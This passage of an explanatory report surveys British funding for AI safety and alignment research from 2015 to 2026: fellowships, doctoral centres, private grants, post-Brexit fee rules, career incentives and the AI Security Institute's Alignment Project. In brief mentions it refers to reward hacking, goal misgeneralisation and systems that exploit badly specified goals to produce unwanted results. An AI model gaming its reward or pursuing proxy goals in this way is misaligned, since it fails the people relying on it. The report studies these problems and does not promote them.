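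| Adrian Weller | 2020 | Trustworthy Machine Learning | Fairness, explanation and robustness |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | 2021 | Advancing Modern Data-Driven Robust AI | Coping with uncertainty and change |
| Philip Torr | 2021 | Robust, Efficient and Trustworthy Learning | Adversarial examples |
| Michael Wooldridge | 2021 | The Large Agent Collider – robust agent-based modelling at scale | Reliable simulations, for example of markets |

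None of the 25 titles mentions alignment. Most of the other fellows worked on applications or general methods, such as cancer treatment, astrophysics and computing with light.

A project could be relevant to safety without its title showing it. Samuel Kaski of Manchester received £4.4 million, the largest of the five awards in 2021, for a project called "Human-AI Research Teams". The University of Oxford's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows* explains that Kaski wanted to help people whose goals were still unclear, such as chemists designing a drug. If they specify the goal imperfectly, the system "will very cleverly produce results we do not want", which is the problem of proxy rewards.

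The fellowships favoured research that companies could use. UKRI put £18 million into the 2021 awards, and 39 partner organisations contributed another £15.7 million. The partners on Torr's £3 million award included Five AI and Facebook. Gal planned to turn real industry problems into public competitions for researchers to build safer tools, according to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*.

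### A doctoral centre and a robotics programme

In February 2019 King's College London and Imperial won funding for a doctoral centre in Safe and Trusted AI, as part of a £100 million national investment. The centre planned to train about 65 students in five yearly intakes, according to King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019). It called a system safe if someone could give some assurance that it would behave correctly, and trusted if the average user could have confidence in it. King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019) named driverless cars and image recognition as areas where AI might already be unsafe.

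The centre concentrated on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down a system's knowledge as explicit rules or models. The STAI CDT's *PhD programme* points out that people can verify such a model and follow its reasoning. For example, a program that plans hospital rotas and contains the rule "never leave a ward without a nurse" can prove that a rota obeys that rule. Nobody can find a rule like that by reading a language model's weights, so the centre's main methods did not suit the models that companies were starting to build. Its students could still change direction. By 2025, one was testing language models that write code and another was about to join a project funded by the AI Security Institute, according to the STAI CDT.

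The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, a £33 million investment by UKRI, covered driverless cars, drones, robots and automated software, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). The Southampton hub had £11.7 million, including £4 million for small starter projects, and seven research groups called nodes had about £3 million each, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*.

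UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* named the first six nodes. York led one on resilience, and Subramanian Ramamoorthy of Edinburgh led one on governance and regulation. The others studied functionality, trust, verifiability and security. The programme's goal was systems that worked as expected for their purpose and were reliable in their legal, ethical and social setting. This goal is sensible for a delivery robot but harder to apply to a general-purpose model.

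### Private money

Private donors were more willing to pay for alignment. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* calls the scheme the first peer-reviewed grants programme for keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial.

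The largest British award, $1.5 million, was for a research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names the recipients as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute won a grant to infer people's preferences from behaviour that includes procrastination and impulsive choices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Some of the money reached ordinary departments through grants to Weller at Cambridge and Wooldridge at Oxford, several years before their Turing fellowships.

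After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy found it hard to judge how well its contribution had worked, because the main purpose was to help a new field grow.

In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave money to Krueger's lab and to two doctoral students in Oxford machine learning groups. Amon Elders received $250,000 for a doctorate with Michael Osborne, probably on robustness and distribution shift. A student of Gal's, who already had a stipend of £15,000 a year, received $41,869 for things like office equipment and a cleaner. Adam Gleave of the fund estimated that $20,000 a year could buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week. Gal's student had worked on causal inference and on government responses to Covid-19, so the fund was partly betting that the student would move into safety later.

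### Foreign students after Brexit

Elders had five doctoral offers, including from Oxford, Cambridge, UCL and Imperial, but was ineligible for most British funding. Gleave blamed the limited funding for non-UK citizens after Brexit. Other funding sources had earlier deadlines, and waiting for them would have delayed the doctorate by a year.

The new rules were better for some students. Before the change, only students from Britain, the rest of the European Union and a few neighbouring countries could apply for UKRI studentships, according to Times Higher Education's *Opening UK PhD funding to international students ‘a big shift’* (2020). EU students who didn't meet the residency rules could have their fees paid but received nothing to live on. UKRI (2020) opened full awards to all nationalities for doctorates starting from the 2021/22 academic year.

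But UKRI normally limited international students to 30% of each intake, and most new EU students now counted as international. The King's and Imperial centre planned an average intake of 13, so it could normally give international students about four places. UKRI also paid fees only at the home rate and didn't allow universities to use its money for the rest of the international fee. A university could waive the difference, find another funder or charge the student.

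International doctoral students can face much higher fees than home students. PhDportal's *Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems* lists recent annual fees of £10,470 for home students and £34,700 for international students on Oxford's doctoral course in autonomous systems, a gap of nearly £97,000 over four years. A new safety group was badly placed to cover that sum because it had few other grants and wanted to recruit from a small worldwide pool.

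### What careers rewarded

The main machine learning conferences accepted some alignment papers. NeurIPS published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on irrational agents in 2018 and Skalse's definition of reward hacking in 2022, and ICML published the goal misgeneralisation paper in 2022. These few acceptances can't show whether reviewers judged alignment papers more harshly than others. That would require comparing acceptance rates for alignment papers and similar papers on other subjects.

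The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine universities' research funding, also did not exclude alignment research. In 2021, publications counted for 60% of the result, benefits outside academia for 25% and the research environment for 15%. Assessors judged publications on originality, significance and rigour, so a theorem about reward hacking could do as well as one about image classifiers. The part on outside benefits probably favoured near-term work, because a department could show that a car company had adopted its verification tool but not that its research had made a future AI system safer. We infer this from the rules and don't know whether it affected hiring.

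Gleave described a more direct pressure in the 2021 grant report. A doctoral student's record strongly affects later job offers, especially for faculty posts, and teams tend to hire people who have done similar work. Students also get the best feedback if they start on topics their colleagues know. A student who cares about alignment but joins a computer vision group may therefore publish on vision, then get a job in vision. Gleave estimated a chance of about 25% that Gal's student would not move to more relevant work within three years. Gleave had also advised prospective students to put the quality of a programme ahead of the chance to study topics they thought important.

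These were one grantmaker's judgements, but Gleave wrote them at the time. Most of the evidence about the topic's reputation comes from later recollections. For example, Krueger recalled a taboo, and Hendrycks recalled that academics were unreceptive. Both may well be right, but they wanted the field to take the risk of extinction more seriously, and neither was speaking specifically about Britain. Krueger also got a job at Cambridge while working openly on alignment.

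In 2015, many AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. This is some evidence on the other side, but signing a broadly worded letter was much less risky than doing a doctorate on the subject.

### Was near-term safety a reasonable choice?

Public funders had good reasons to prefer near-term safety. When they chose the first fellows in 2019, hospitals and car companies were already trying out machine learning, and few people used general-purpose models. A funder could find out within a year how often a retinal scanner made mistakes on photographs from another country. Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in trained agents in 2021, and only in simple video games. The money also kept experts in universities who could later work on more capable models, as Gal did.

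It is also unclear how often funders rejected proposals for alignment research. Lists of winners leave out unsuccessful applicants, and few British academics worked on the subject. Kaski's award suggests that a proposal about badly specified goals could succeed if it had a practical use. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI, also supported the Oxford work on incentives in systems with several agents.

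Still, these reasons justify giving alignment only a small share of the money, not leaving it without a scheme. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $250,000 for one doctorate. At that price, Torr's £3 million would have covered about 16 at 2021 exchange rates. Britain didn't have enough supervisors for 16 alignment students, but a few early studentships and lectureships could have started to reduce the shortage.

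### Public money for alignment by 2026

In 2023 public funders still mostly used the term "trustworthy AI". That June, a consortium led by Southampton won £31 million to develop trustworthy and secure AI, according to King's College London's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023). Just before the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, UKRI (2023) announced 12 new AI doctoral centres. The centre at York is devoted entirely to safety, but concentrates on assuring autonomous systems throughout their lives, according to the University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)*.

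The AI Security Institute funded research more directly concerned with the most capable models. Its first grants programme chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. One grant went to Adel Bibi at Oxford, who is working with Torr on how to test and certify AI agents that send emails or make bank payments (Oxford Robotics Institute, *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*).

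In 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute could also offer computing power and advice from its researchers.

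This and the ARIA programme on mathematical guarantees together offer far more than British public funders offered for alignment before 2023. But some of the money is private or foreign, and British universities will receive only part of it because some goes to researchers abroad. Universities may also find it hard to build a department on this funding. In February the government promised a second round for that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.
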